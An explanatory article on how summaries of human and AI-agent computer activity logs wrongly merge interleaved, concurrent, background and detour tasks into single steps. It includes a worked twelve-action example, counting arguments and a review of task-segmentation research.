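# How Summaries of Computer Activity Merge Separate Tasks into One Step

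## What a summary of computer activity does with a log

A summary of computer activity is a short account of what a person or an AI agent did on a computer, in what order and with what result. An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and does it by running commands, opening web pages or editing files. The software that writes the summary, now usually another language model, works from an action log, a time-ordered record of what happened on the machine. Each entry in the log, such as a click, a keystroke or a command, is called an action. Firms use these summaries to learn how people do their jobs or use a product, and people who hand work to agents use them to catch up on what the agents did in their absence.

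### What a log contains

Logs of human activity vary considerably between recording tools. In *A Reference Data Model for Process-Related User Interaction Logs*, Abb and Rehse (2022) reviewed 20 research publications, found 12 distinct approaches to recording, and identified six fields that recur in more than half. These are the type of action (such as a left click or a key press), the element on the screen that received it, the application, the element's place inside the application (a cell sits in a worksheet, which sits in a workbook), any text the user typed, and the time. The time is the only field that all 12 approaches record. The list has no field for the task. Most of the logs had no information linking an action to a particular job, and in the commercial tools that Abb and Rehse also examined, a person has to add that information by hand.

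Many recorders also save screenshots. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired professionals to do 16 work tasks, from data analysis to logo design. The professionals used a recording tool that stored every mouse and keyboard action with a screenshot from the same moment.

Agents leave a different kind of record because they act mostly through tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model calls them. *Handle tool calls*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the format. A tool call has an identifier, the name of the tool and an input, such as "San Francisco, CA" for a weather lookup. The software runs the tool and sends back a result with the same identifier, the content ("15 degrees") and, if the call failed, an error flag. Tools for operating a browser or desktop follow the same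 pattern, except that the result may include an image of the screen. The identifier matches a result to its call, but no field in the format names the job that the call was part of. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes coding agents' records as tool calls and results interleaved with the model's own commentary.

### Why people seldom read it raw

A single action in a log often means little on its own. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example click(1900.8, 29.5), a mouse click at a pair of screen coordinates. The click brought an app called Codex to the front, but this is clear only from comparing the screenshots from before and after. People can also do the same thing and leave quite different entries. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues,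 2026) mentions a screen-reader user who presses Tab six times to reach a button that a sighted user points at. Clicking a Save button and pressing Ctrl+S also look unrelated in a log, though both save the file.

Logs are also long. The human sessions that Wang and colleagues recorded averaged 5,831 raw actions. Merging consecutive key presses and scrolls, and turning two quick clicks into one double click, reduced the average to 981, which is still a lot to read about one piece of work. Jiang and colleagues, who worked with 38 of these sessions, count about 1,300 events per session over an average of 68 minutes, or about one every three seconds.

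The agents that Wang and colleagues set to the same tasks averaged only 34 actions, partly because an agent can type an entire file in one action where a person types a phrase. But that figure is from 2025, and the tasks were fairly contained. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers, who reported agent runs lasting from under half an hour to more than 19 hours. The two with the longest runs needed two hours or more to make sense of the output. *Atlas* gives the example of a researcher who returns in the morning to an agent that has gone through more than 120 papers, run 46 experiments and produced 166 reports. Overnight, the agent also narrowed six model families to two and adopted a scoring threshold that threw out partially correct answers. Anyone interpreting the findings needs to know about both choices, but in the transcript they are buried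 in hours of output. People understandably skim. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight of agents as spot-checking and rules of thumb, with little full review.

Products condense the activity they display. *AgentStepper* (2026), which presents a debugging tool for coding agents, uses a language model to summarize each event in one sentence. This makes the entries easier to read but doesn't reduce their number. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines calls to certain outside services by default into a single line such as "Called slack 3 times", which users can expand with a keystroke. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News in February 2026, explained that the product's first model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds, while newer ones often run for minutes, hours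 or days and produce too much output for a terminal window. Some users objected, and one asked what useful information "Read 4 files" gives. This seems a fair complaint, since such a line counts actions by tool but doesn't show why the files were read.

### Choosing the groups and writing the labels

To convey purpose, a summarizer has to group related actions and describe each group. Wang and colleagues describe this as dividing the activity into meaningful intervals, then annotating each interval with the sub-goal it served. In one of their spreadsheet examples, adjusting a column's width, making the header row bold and adding borders become a single item, "apply formatting to data sheet". Each such item is a step, and the phrase attached to it is its label.

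*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 12 people used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that operates a web browser. The interface lists every action the agent takes and replaces a group of actions with a summary when the user collapses it. Most participants found the full text verbose or repetitive, and several valued the summaries when they returned to a task after doing something else. The paper concludes that a list detailed enough to expose errors overwhelms people, while a summary of the overall process can hide those errors.

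WorkflowView, which Microsoft researchers published in June 2026, is a simple example of how logged actions become labels. The paper describing it, *Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows* (Verma and Counts, 2026), distinguishes actions, activities and workflows. Activities are readable units of behaviour, such as "reviewing comments", and they make up larger workflows, such as collaborating on a document. Raw logs are too fine-grained for this, since formatting one document can take hundreds of actions over 10 or 15 minutes. WorkflowView therefore works in layers. In the first, a language model receives the actions in order and describes them in detail in plain language, leaving out some apparent noise. In the second, a model receives this description instead of the log and is prompted to state concisely what the user was trying to accomplish, focusing on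 the end goal. Where a project needs it, a third layer sorts these statements into categories.

In one of their examples, the log is a long string of clicks on icons, checkboxes and buttons with names like "Add to list" and "Done". WorkflowView turns it into "Create a Walgreens shopping list and add personal care and shower essentials items." The user's assignment was to create a new list and add four items from the shop's personal care category, so the label is close. Across 2,022 browser tasks, the average similarity between the generated description and the true one was 0.91, on a measure where 1 means the two match in meaning. Such scores tend to be high even for loosely related sentences, so a second test is perhaps more informative. When Verma and Counts searched the whole collection for the true description closest to each generated one, the top result was the right one 86% of the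 time.

A label is still an inference. The log of one hotel booking in the collection records clicks on "17" and "20" in a calendar but has no entry for the month. The generated description put the stay in April, but the assignment was for May. Experienced users seem wary of such inferences. The 12 whom Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed about coding agents for *From Watching to Steering* questioned the reliability of agent-written summaries and preferred accounts that stay close to observable actions.

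The browser test does not cover how to choose which actions belong together. Each log held the actions for exactly one task, so the actions were already grouped before WorkflowView began, and the second layer is set up to produce one task description for any input. When Verma and Counts applied the method to Microsoft Word, they grouped actions by time, taking those from up to 30 minutes before and after a user accepted text from the built-in AI tool.

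Some evidence suggests that grouping causes most of the errors. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues compared their system's annotations of 30 logs with ones made by hand, and inspected 136 errors at the level where single actions combine into procedures such as searching or editing. In 93% of these errors, the system had grouped the actions differently from the human annotator, while in the other 7% the groups matched and only the label was wrong. Many of the grouping errors are judgment calls. For example, opening one browser, dismissing it, switching to another and running a search can reasonably be treated as one step or several.

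A thread is all the actions in a log that serve one task, whether or not they are next to each other. A wrong merge is a step that contains actions from more than one thread but is labeled as one task. This is a worse error than splitting a task into too many steps, because it labels part of one task as another. Splitting the browser search above into three steps would make the summary longer, but it would still describe the same task.

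### A log of twelve actions

Suppose an agent has two jobs one afternoon, booking a train to Lyon and filing an expense claim for a hotel stay. It also answers a chat message from a colleague, Sam. The log covers the whole computer, so it also includes entries from a backup program that the agent is not directing. For simplicity, the entries are already in plain words, as if something like WorkflowView's first layer had translated the clicks and coordinates.

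| No. | Action | Thread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open rail site | A, train |
| 2 | Search trains to Lyon | A, train |
| 3 | Open expense form | B, expenses |
| 4 | Attach hotel receipt | B, expenses |
| 5 | Select a train | A, train |
| 6 | Backup program starts uploading | C, backup |
| 7 | Enter passenger name | A, train |
| 8 | Reply to Sam's chat message | D, chat reply |
| 9 | Enter hotel amount | B, expenses |
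| 10 | Pay fare | A, train |
| 11 | Backup finishes | C, backup |
| 12 | Submit expense form | B, expenses |

The third column is the answer key. A real log would not have it. Now suppose that a summarizer cuts the log into unbroken runs, on the assumption that neighbouring actions belong together, and gives each run a label:

| Label | Actions in the step | Threads in the step |
|---|---|---|
| "Searched for trains" | 1–4 | A, B |
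| "Booked the train" | 5–10 | A, B, C, D |
| "Submitted the expense report" | 11–12 | B, C |

Each label names something the agent did, since it searched for trains, booked one and submitted the expense report. But each step also wrongly merges actions from different threads, and half of the 12 actions (3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 11) are under a label that describes another thread. Only the final action of the expense claim is under the expense label. Opening the form and attaching the receipt are under the search for trains, and entering the hotel amount is under the booking. The summary omits the message to Sam and the backup, which was uploading while the agent entered the passenger's name and paid the fare.

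## The assumption that neighbouring actions share a task

The summary of the train booking and the expense claim went wrong because its summarizer could only cut the log into pieces. Under the contiguity assumption, every step is an unbroken run of the log, so a step that contains actions 5 and 10 must also contain 6, 7, 8 and 9. The summarizer therefore could not put actions 1, 2, 5, 7 and 10 into a step about the train without including the actions between them.

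The assumption is often part of how a segment is defined. *Discovering executable routine specifications from user interaction logs* (2021), which looks for repeated office tasks in records of employees' computer use, defines segments as non-overlapping parts of a log, each covering one task "from start to end". Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues define segments as contiguous runs of interactions, then group contiguous segments under a goal. These definitions are convenient, but they combine three claims that can each be true or false independently.

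### Three claims in one

One claim is that each step in the summary is an unbroken run of actions. A program can follow this rule whatever the log contains. In the twelve-action log, only two of the 11 pairs of neighbouring actions (1–2 and 3–4) share a thread, but the summarizer still cut the log into three runs.

Another claim is that an action probably serves the same task as the action before it. A program can rely on this and still produce steps that other tasks interrupt. *Identifying Task-based Sessions in Search Engine Query Logs* (Lucchese, Orlando and colleagues, 2011) describes one such program, QC-htc, which works on a simple kind of action log in which every action is a web search. QC-htc first joins each query to the next one if the two are similar enough, which gives short unbroken runs. It then merges runs that seem to belong to one task, even when other queries came between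 them.

The remaining claim, exclusivity, is that every action serves exactly one task. Jiang and colleagues accept exclusivity for tasks but not contiguity. Their system divides a log into activities, each with one local objective (such as submitting a request to change a web page), and assigns each activity to exactly one task. A task's activities can be scattered across the log, but the system still assumes contiguity within each activity, which it builds from consecutive events. If an activity contains a switch between tasks, assigning the whole activity to one task cannot separate them.

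An action doesn't always belong to exactly one task, even where neighbouring actions nearly always share one. Suppose an agent logs in once to a company travel site to book a train and to download an invoice for an expense claim. The login serves both tasks, wherever the summarizer divides the activity. Other actions serve no task. The people who sorted 2,004 search queries by hand for Lucchese and colleagues placed 1,424 in tasks and discarded the rest as meaningless.

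### How many groupings contiguity rules out

A log of n actions has n − 1 gaps between neighbours. If each step must consist of consecutive actions, a summarizer either starts a new step at each gap or continues the current one, so it can group the log in 2^(n−1) ways. For 12 actions, that is 2^11, or 2,048.

Without contiguity, but still with each action in exactly one group, the number of groupings is the Bell number B(n). To calculate it, take the first action and choose k of the other n − 1 actions to leave out of its group. There are C(n−1, k) ways to choose them, where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n − 1. The k actions left out can then form groups among themselves in B(k) ways. Adding up the cases gives

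B(n) = C(n−1, 0)·B(0) + C(n−1, 1)·B(1) + … + C(n−1, n−1)·B(n−1), with B(0) = 1.

A textbook page from Whitman College gives the calculation for four items as 1·1 + 3·1 + 3·2 + 1·5 = 15. The larger values below come from *Bell or exponential numbers*, an entry in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

| Actions in the log | Contiguous groupings | All groupings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
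| 4 | 8 | 15 |
| 8 | 128 | 4,140 |
| 12 | 2,048 | 4,213,597 |

With three actions, requiring each task to be an unbroken run of actions rules out only one grouping. In that grouping, actions 1 and 3 share a task and action 2 belongs to another, which is the smallest possible interruption. With 12 actions, the same requirement rules out all but about one in 2,000 groupings.

This is partly a benefit, because a summarizer has far less to search through and can record its answer as a short list of cut points. But none of the 2,048 groupings that cuts can produce is correct for the train and expenses log, so a better language model would not help.

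### How many switches a short summary hides

The twelve actions belong, in order, to threads A A B B A C A D B A C B. This log has nine switches, which are points where an action belongs to a different thread from the action before it.

Suppose the activity contains s switches between tasks and a contiguous summary divides it into m steps. The summary has m − 1 boundaries, and each falls between two neighbouring actions, so it can coincide with at most one switch. At least s − (m − 1) switches must therefore fall inside steps. The summary needs at least s + 1 steps for no switch to fall inside a step.

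For the example, that means 10 steps for 12 actions, and eight of those steps contain a single action. A three-step summary hides at least 10 − 3 = 7 switches between tasks. The summary in the previous section hides exactly seven because both of its boundaries fall on switches, so placing the boundaries elsewhere would not hide fewer.

Hidden switches are not the same as misplaced actions, and the number of misplaced actions does depend on the cuts:

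| Grouping | Steps | Actions under another thread's label |
|---|---|---|
| Contiguous: 1–4, 5–10, 11–12 | 3 | 6 |
| Contiguous: 1–2, 3–4, 5–12 | 3 | 5 |
| Contiguous, with a cut at every switch | 10 | 0 |
| One step per thread, not contiguous | 4 | 0 |

If each label names one thread, no division into three contiguous steps can get below five. The second grouping reaches five, with a single thread in each of its first two steps and all seven hidden switches in the third.

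The gap between four steps and ten comes from threads that the agent leaves and later resumes. Lucchese and colleagues count a "jump" whenever two successive queries of the same task have other queries between them. In their example of nine queries, one task has queries 1 to 4, another has 5 and 7, and a third has 6, 8 and 9, which makes two jumps. A thread with no jumps is one run, and each jump adds a run, so the total number of runs, s + 1, equals the number of threads plus the number of jumps. This gives 3 + 2 = 5 runs in the nine-query example and 4 + 6 = 10 in the train and expenses log. A contiguous summary that keeps threads separate therefore needs one step for each thread and another for each return to a thread.

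### The case for unbroken runs

The case for contiguity has four premises, and each has something to it.

Neighbouring actions usually share a task because people do much of their work in stretches on a single task. Lucchese and colleagues divided their search log into sessions wherever a user paused for more than 26 minutes. Of the 307 sessions, 162 contained only one task, so every pair of neighbouring searches in them shared a task.

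The sessions with several tasks, however, tended to be longer and contained about 74% of the queries. When Lucchese and colleagues treated every session as one task, the result scored 0.65 on the F-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards groups that contain all of a task and nothing else. Splitting sessions at every pause of more than five minutes reduced the score to 0.28, because it also broke up individual tasks. The best method that compared the content of queries reached 0.81.

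A long log can contain many task switches even when neighbouring actions usually share a task. Suppose that 95% of neighbouring pairs do. A log of 1,001 actions has 1,000 neighbouring pairs, so it has 50 switches. If each step of a summary covers an unbroken run of actions, the summary needs 51 steps to keep the tasks separate. A ten-step summary has only nine boundaries between steps, so at least 41 switches fall within steps.

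The best defence of the assumption is that adjacency is still a useful cue and takes little computation to use. QC-htc, which begins by grouping queries into runs of neighbours, scored 0.80, against 0.81 for a version that compares every pair of queries in a session. If there are half as many runs as queries, QC-htc needs at most about a quarter of the comparisons. This seems right, but it only supports starting with neighbours, because QC-htc owes its score partly to later merging runs that are not adjacent, which a contiguity rule would forbid.

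Readers want events in order because it helps them trace the consequences of a mistake. In one study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people looked at finished agent runs in several formats, including a short written justification of the answer with links to screenshots. Three had trouble working out where they were in the process. One explained that an early error makes everything after it unreliable, and that this is especially hard to check when the account reverses the order of the steps.

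But order is only one thing readers want. Suh and colleagues argue that a sequential log, regardless of its length, may not match the question a researcher has about a run. One neuroscientist they interviewed built a matrix by hand, with brain areas as rows, phases of a task as columns and the verdict on a hypothesis in each cell. Reading the agent's log from beginning to end would not have revealed the patterns in that matrix.

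Grouping by thread can also preserve the order of actions within each thread. Actions 1, 2, 5, 7 and 10 can stay in sequence inside a step about the train. The reader loses the order between threads, such as the fact that the agent opened the expense form before it paid the fare, but a label could restore this by listing the action numbers or times. Atlas, an interface built by Suh and colleagues, offers both a tree of the agent's decisions and a "walk mode" that presents the run turn by turn, and it keeps the reader's place when they change views. The 14 researchers who tried Atlas reported a lower workload than with an ordinary chat interface, but the comparison tested the whole interface, so it is unclear how much having both views contributed.

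Short lists of steps are easier to read. Participants in the early research for *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) found that too many fine steps were verbose and disrupted their work, but that a step with too many operations was hard to interpret and verify. The resulting tool, Pista, ends a step when the agent changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later results. It groups the smaller operations needed for that change or decision into the same step.

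When tasks alternate, this preference for short lists is a reason not to require contiguous steps. In the example, a summary with one step per thread has four steps, while an equally accurate contiguous summary needs ten. A contiguous summarizer therefore has to either list many fragments or shorten the list by mixing tasks within a step. *FOCAL* (2026), which presents a system for summarizing desktop activity, gives an example of fragmentation. In one session, a user downloaded an image, edited it in Photoshop and prepared slides in PowerPoint, returning at some point to an earlier objective. FOCAL recovered the three tasks, while a simpler program broke the same work into many short segments with no stable connection to any task.

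A defender of contiguity could answer that a summary may leave actions out. If the summarizer drops the backup and the reply to Sam, the threads of the remaining nine actions are A A B B A A B A B, which have five switches and need six steps instead of ten. But this reduction depends on recognizing which actions are unimportant, and the train booking and the expense claim still alternate.

A summarizer can produce unbroken runs while work is in progress, because it never has to reopen a run it has closed. It can keep only the current step in memory and send finished steps to the reader at once. This also makes a long recording easy to process in pieces. *NextMe-800* (2026), a project on anticipating what people will do from months of first-person video, uses a language model to describe the video in batches. When the model joins two batches, its instructions allow it to merge only the last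 event of one with the first event of the next, so an activity that the person resumes several batches later becomes a new event at that level of description.

A system can work live without assuming that neighbouring actions share a task. The system of Jiang and colleagues processes activities in the order of the log. For each task found so far, it keeps a short profile containing a summary of the task and the names of recurring files, sites and other artifacts. It compares each new activity with these profiles and adds it to the closest task, or opens a new task if none fits. It can therefore add an action to a booking that the user left an hour ago without changing the steps in between.

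Unbroken runs also can't always be identified immediately. Jiang and colleagues work backward through the log to group events into small meaningful actions, because they can tell that an edit, for example, is complete only from later events. A live summarizer that ends a run too early would make mistakes even when tasks are not interleaved.

Still, grouping only neighbouring actions has an advantage in a live summary, because the items would stay as first shown. Jiang and colleagues found that assigning activities one at a time splits a task when its objective drifts or a long interruption separates its parts, so their system makes a final pass over all the tasks and merges those with the same objective. In a live summary, that pass might merge two items after a reader has read both. A sensible compromise is to show unbroken runs of actions while the agent works and regroup them by task when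 it finishes.

### Coarse steps and wrong merges

Suppose an agent books a train to Lyon and a hotel there, and the summary records both as one step, "planned the trip". The step is coarse but not misleading, because both bookings are part of planning the trip. If it also covered an expense claim for a stay on an earlier trip, it would wrongly merge two separate tasks.

Jiang and colleagues' hierarchy of objectives suggests a test for coarse steps. The parts of an objective are its components or preconditions, and together they account for the activity recorded under it. For example, "Iterate on the design" divides into implementing changes and validating the fix. A coarse step passes if its label names an objective of this kind and every action in the step contributes to that objective. "Booked the train" fails for actions 5–10 of the example because entering a hotel amount on an expense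 form does not help to book a train.

Whether a group passes the test depends on its label as well as on the actions in it. A summarizer could label actions 1–5 "Handled travel admin" without a wrong merge, because that is true of both the train booking and the expense claim. "Booked the train and worked on the expense claim" would also pass, since it presents the work as two tasks, although a reader could not tell which action belonged to which task. Almost any group passes if the label is vague enough, but a label like "Used the computer" is useless because it is true of everything the agent did.

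Defining tasks more broadly also changes the number of switches. If the train and the expenses count as one thread, the log has six switches instead of nine. A summary then needs seven contiguous steps to keep the threads apart, and a three-step summary hides at least four switches. The backup and the chat reply still interrupt the work, because no reasonable description of travel admin includes them.

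Tests of summarizers can fail to distinguish steps that wrongly merge separate tasks from steps that are just coarser than a human annotator's. Of the 136 errors that Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues inspected, 36.8% were cases where the system had merged neighbouring segments that the annotator kept apart. Many of those steps were probably just coarser, so the figure is not a rate of wrong merges.

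### When the assumption is harmless

Grouping only consecutive actions into a step does no harm if the log contains one task, as each of the browser logs in Verma and Counts's test did. It also does no harm if the agent finishes each task before starting the next. One step per task is then enough, and the only remaining difficulty is placing the boundaries between steps correctly. Very small steps are safe too, since a step with one action can't contain a switch between tasks.

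Some wrong merges hardly matter. If the message to Sam was just a thank-you, a reader loses little when the summary "Booked the train" leaves it out. But the reader needs to know if the agent agreed to a deadline in that message. The number of hidden switches is the same in both cases, so a summarizer cannot use the bound to work out which merges matter.

Grouping neighbouring actions is also much safer after something else has separated the threads. The train actions alone form a log of five entries. A summarizer can cut that log after the search and label the two parts "searched for trains" and "booked the train". Neither step contains an action from the expense claim, and each is an unbroken run within the train thread, although other actions interrupt the second in the full log.

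## Interleaved work, concurrent work, background processes and detours

In the twelve-action log, entries from other threads appear between the train-booking actions. The agent leaves the booking for the expense claim and later returns, a backup program adds two entries, and the agent stops to answer Sam. A second agent working on the expense claim at the same time would also add entries between the train actions. These cases differ in who is acting and when, which affects what a log must contain before anyone can separate the threads.

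### The four situations

In interleaved work, a person or agent alternates between threads, leaving each one and later resuming it. In the example, the agent leaves the train booking after action 2 and resumes it at action 5, and it resumes the expense claim at action 9. Only one of these threads advances at a time, and the agent chooses when to switch between them.

Concurrent work consists of threads that run at the same time. If one agent booked the train while another filed the expense claim, a log of all their actions in time order could look exactly like the log of a single agent alternating between the two tasks. With two agents, however, the order of one thread's actions relative to the other's would be mostly accidental.

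If software merges a actions from one agent and b from another into one log, keeping each agent's actions in sequence, the log can have C(a+b, a) different orders. Only two of these orders keep each agent's actions together, out of 20 when each agent takes three actions and 184,756 when each takes ten. If all orders are equally likely, the expected number of switches between agents is 2ab/(a+b), which is ten for two agents with ten actions each. Real agents don't mix this evenly, since one may spend minutes on a single command while the other takes many small steps. Still, assuming that each agent's actions form one unbroken run is a poor guess when agents work in parallel.

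A background process, like the backup in the example, is a program that runs alongside other work without a person or agent directing it. It often leaves one entry when it starts and another when it finishes, with unrelated actions in between. The recording software can itself be a background process. In the human work sessions that Jiang and colleagues analyzed, the screen recorder added its own setup, screenshot and shutdown operations to the logs.

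A detour is a brief switch to another task before the first one resumes. *FOCAL* tests whether a summarizer can pick up the first task again, using 100 sessions of this form (A→B→A) in its DesktopBench test set. The reply to Sam is a less tidy detour because it interrupts the train booking after action 7, but the agent enters the hotel amount before returning to pay the fare.

| Situation | Possible order of entries | What would identify it |
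|---|---|---|
| Interleaving | A A B B A B | One worker, who returns to both threads |
| Concurrent work | A B A A B B | Two workers, or threads with overlapping start and end times |
| Background process | A C A A C A | Entries from a program that nobody was directing |
| Detour | A A D A A | One short stretch of D, then a return to A |

The first two rows would still be correct if their orders were swapped, so a log that records only the order of actions is not enough to tell interleaved work from concurrent work.

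### Hard cases

Someone writing a report about laptops might open a shop's website, read a price and go back to the report. If the price is for the report, the lookup is part of the report thread and the log contains no task switch, even though the person changed applications twice. If they were thinking of buying a laptop for themselves, the lookup was a detour. The log entries may be identical in both cases until the person either puts the price in the report or leaves it out. A useful test is whether the person would have looked up the price if they had not been writing the report.

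The order of activities does not distinguish an interruption from interleaved work. Besides its interruption sessions, DesktopBench has 320 sessions of interleaved work across applications, which *FOCAL* assembles from recordings of single tasks using 20 patterns. One pattern goes from video editing to reference material and back, the same A→B→A order as an interruption. Jiang and colleagues count exploratory search separately from task switching and found it in 87% of the sessions they studied, so treating every search as a detour would add many switches that never happened.

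A login that serves two tasks is difficult for a different reason, because the number of switches depends on which thread the login is assigned to. Suppose an agent logs in to a travel site, searches for a train (thread A) and downloads an invoice for an expense claim (thread B). If the login belongs to both threads, the only switch is between the search and the download. If each action must belong to a single thread, there is still one switch when the login is assigned to A, but there are two when it is assigned to B. That choice is arbitrary, so it makes more sense to count a switch only where neighbouring actions share no thread. A summary could mention the login in both steps or give it a step of its own.

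Correcting a mistake normally belongs to the same thread as the mistake. If a person pastes text into the wrong field of a form and then moves it, both actions are part of completing the form. But if the agent notices while filling in the expense claim that it chose the wrong train, going back to change the train is a switch to the train thread. Some mistakes involve two threads. For example, an agent might accidentally type the train fare into the expense form and then delete it. Both actions make sense under the expense claim, because someone checking the claim may need to know that it briefly contained the wrong amount.

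Work that continues after the agent has moved on is also hard to assign to a thread. A coding agent might start a build, which turns source code into a program that can run, for task A and work on task B while it waits. The entry for the end of the build appears among the actions for B, but both build entries belong to A because the build serves A. The log therefore switches from B to A and back, although the agent never stopped working on B. If the agent then reads the build's errors and fixes them, it has returned to A. The backup in the twelve-action log has its own thread because it serves neither the train booking nor the expense claim. Knowing that a process ran in the background is therefore not enough to assign its entries to a thread.

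A detour can also grow. For example, Sam's message might ask for sales figures that take the agent 30 actions to find. No particular number of actions turns a detour into a task, but it matters whether the agent comes back to the detour later. A→B→A is a detour if the stretch of B is short. A→B→A→B is interleaving, because the agent has left and resumed both threads. If the agent never resumes A, it did one task and then another.

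Nobody can be sure an excursion is a detour until it ends. *A Diary Study of Task Switching and Interruptions* (Czerwinski, Horvitz and Wilhite, 2004) cites earlier research, based on 29 hours of video of mobile professionals, which found that 40% of the time they did not immediately resume the interrupted task. A summary written during the work would therefore have to treat the label "detour" as provisional.

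Switching between tasks can take several actions. *The Hidden Cost of Window Management* (2018) distinguishes the interruption, the first action that prepares the screen for the next task, and the start of work on that task. Minimizing a window to uncover another is preparation, and it belongs with the next task because it serves that task. The researchers had video, so they could place the start of work more precisely by using signs that an action log would not record, such as a person pointing at the screen or remarking "oh yes, here I was!"

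### Ten kinds of log from one office

A more systematic classification comes from robotic process automation, in which software robots repeat office routines through the same screens people use. Developers want to extract examples of a routine from logs of ordinary work, so they need to know which actions belong to it. Agostinelli, Marrella and Mecella (2021), in *Exploring the Challenge of Automated Segmentation in Robotic Process Automation*, divided this problem into ten cases, based on an administration office at Sapienza University of Rome.

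The office handles two routines. For a travel request, an employee logs in to email, opens the message, downloads a spreadsheet and opens it along with a Google form. For each piece of information, the employee then selects a cell, copies it, clicks a field in the form and pastes. Submitting the form completes the request. The other routine is for travellers who want to use their own car and need insurance. The employee logs in to email, opens the message, follows a link, and approves or rejects the request.

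Each complete pass through a routine is an execution, which corresponds to a thread. Two colleagues' travel requests are therefore two executions of the same routine. The ten cases depend on how many routines the log contains, what the employee interleaves, and whether the routines have actions in common:

| Contents of the log | Nothing interleaved | Executions of the same routine | Different routines | Both kinds of interleaving |
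|---|---|---|---|---|
| One routine | 1.1 | 1.2 | – | – |
| Several routines, no shared actions | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Several routines, shared actions | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

In case 2.2, the employee might alternate between two travel requests but finish both before starting on insurance requests. In case 2.3, the employee alternates between a travel request and an insurance request but never has two travel requests in progress. Case 2.2 is harder in one respect, because copying a cell suggests a travel request rather than an insurance request but doesn't show whose travel request it is.

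The office fits case 3 because both routines involve logging in and opening an email. To construct examples of case 2, Agostinelli and colleagues had to suppose that neither routine needed those actions. The employee may log in once for the whole day, so a single login can belong to the threads for all of that day's requests. The employee opens an email separately for each request, so each opening belongs to one thread, but the summarizer needs more than the action itself to identify which one.

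These cases cover interleaving in detail but the other three situations only briefly. Agostinelli and colleagues treat actions that serve no routine, such as resizing a window, as noise that a segmentation method should filter out. They treat corrective actions, which they call redundant, the same way because a robot should not repeat a person's mistakes. A summary of what someone did has a different purpose and may need to keep these actions. When a routine is spread over several people's computers, they suggest merging the logs and treating the result as one of the ten cases. Concurrent work then looks interleaved, and is harder to segment unless the merged log records which computer each action came from.

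### What the methods could handle, then and now

Agostinelli and colleagues also assessed 12 existing methods against the ten cases, based on what the papers about those methods reported. Nine could handle only logs without interleaving. Some of these split the log at long pauses, which helps little when a person switches quickly between two tasks.

Three methods could at least partly handle interleaving. Agostinelli, Marrella and Mecella's own method, which they describe in the companion chapter *Automated Segmentation of User Interface Logs*, had the widest coverage. It handled all six cases without shared actions, but it needed a model of each routine's permitted actions and their order in advance. Providing these models is feasible for an office with two known routines, but the method would not help much with a log of unplanned work.

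They concluded that no method properly handled actions shared by several executions. However, one entry in their table gives full credit for case 3.1 to a method by Fazzinga and colleagues. That method can match only kinds of action to routines, not individual occurrences, so it could not link a particular email to its request. The overall conclusion therefore seems right, although it describes the field in 2021.

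Later the same year, Agostinelli, Leotta and Marrella presented a method for cases 1.1, 2.1, 2.3, 3.1 and 3.3 in *Interactive Segmentation of User Interface Logs*. It could separate different routines that shared kinds of action, even when the employee interleaved them. It did not need complete models of the routines, but it needed their final actions, and human experts had to reject patterns that could not be real routines. A follow-up paper, *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Support the Segments Compliance Analysis* (Agostinelli, Acitelli and colleagues, 2022), acknowledges that the method loses accuracy when executions of the same routine are interleaved, so two colleagues' travel requests could still get mixed together.

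Methods that recognized tasks in user interaction data without task models or labeled examples were still built on the assumption that people finish one task before starting another. Rebmann and van der Aa (2024), in *Recognizing task-level events from user interaction data*, made this assumption, called it a key limitation, and noted that it applied to all such methods so far. Their system looks for objects such as order numbers. They suggested that these could help connect actions that are not next to each other, but left that for future work.

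*Accurate and Noise-Tolerant Extraction of Routine Logs in Robotic Process Automation* (De Leoni, Khan and Agostinelli, October 2025) still cuts the log into unbroken runs, ending each one at an action known to complete a routine. Suppose the employee in Rome starts a travel form, approves an insurance request and then finishes and submits the form. The method would cut after the approval and again after the submission, so the first run would contain the insurance request and half the travel request. This is a wrong merge if the run's label mentions only insurance.

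De Leoni and colleagues tested their method on logs after removing some actions at random and adding others. This is a reasonable test of whether the method tolerates human error, but not of whether it handles interleaved tasks, because a stray action is not part of a second task that the person later resumes.

By August 2026, at least one such method no longer had the limitation that Rebmann and van der Aa described. Jiang and colleagues' system can handle interleaved tasks without knowing them in advance, but it still cannot represent a login that serves two tasks.

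### How often people switch

Field studies suggest that interleaving is a normal way to work. *Constant, Constant, Multi-tasking Craziness* (González and Mark, 2004) reports on 14 analysts, developers and managers at an investment management company. An observer sat behind each person for three days and noted every action to the second. Outside formal meetings and personal time, people spent about three minutes on one event, such as a phone call or work in a spreadsheet, before another began.

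Many of those changes took place within the same piece of work. González and Mark therefore grouped related events into "working spheres", larger units such as a project or a problem to solve. People worked in about ten spheres a day. Each sphere received an average of 33.5 minutes a day in stretches averaging 11.5 minutes, so a typical sphere was split into roughly three stretches. A summary that gave each sphere one unbroken step would be wrong for most such days.

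An action log would capture only part of this switching, because people used their PCs for just 37% of the day. Some switches were to conversations with colleagues, which a log might record only as a gap in the middle of a task.

In the diary study by Czerwinski and colleagues, ten office workers, including a stockbroker, a professor and a web designer, recorded an average of 50 task switches over a week, or about ten per working day. The averages from the investment company imply nearly 30 stretches of work a day. The jobs were different, but the method probably explains some of the gap, because people keeping a diary decide which switches to record. González and Mark had rejected diaries for their own study because they considered them disruptive and inaccurate.

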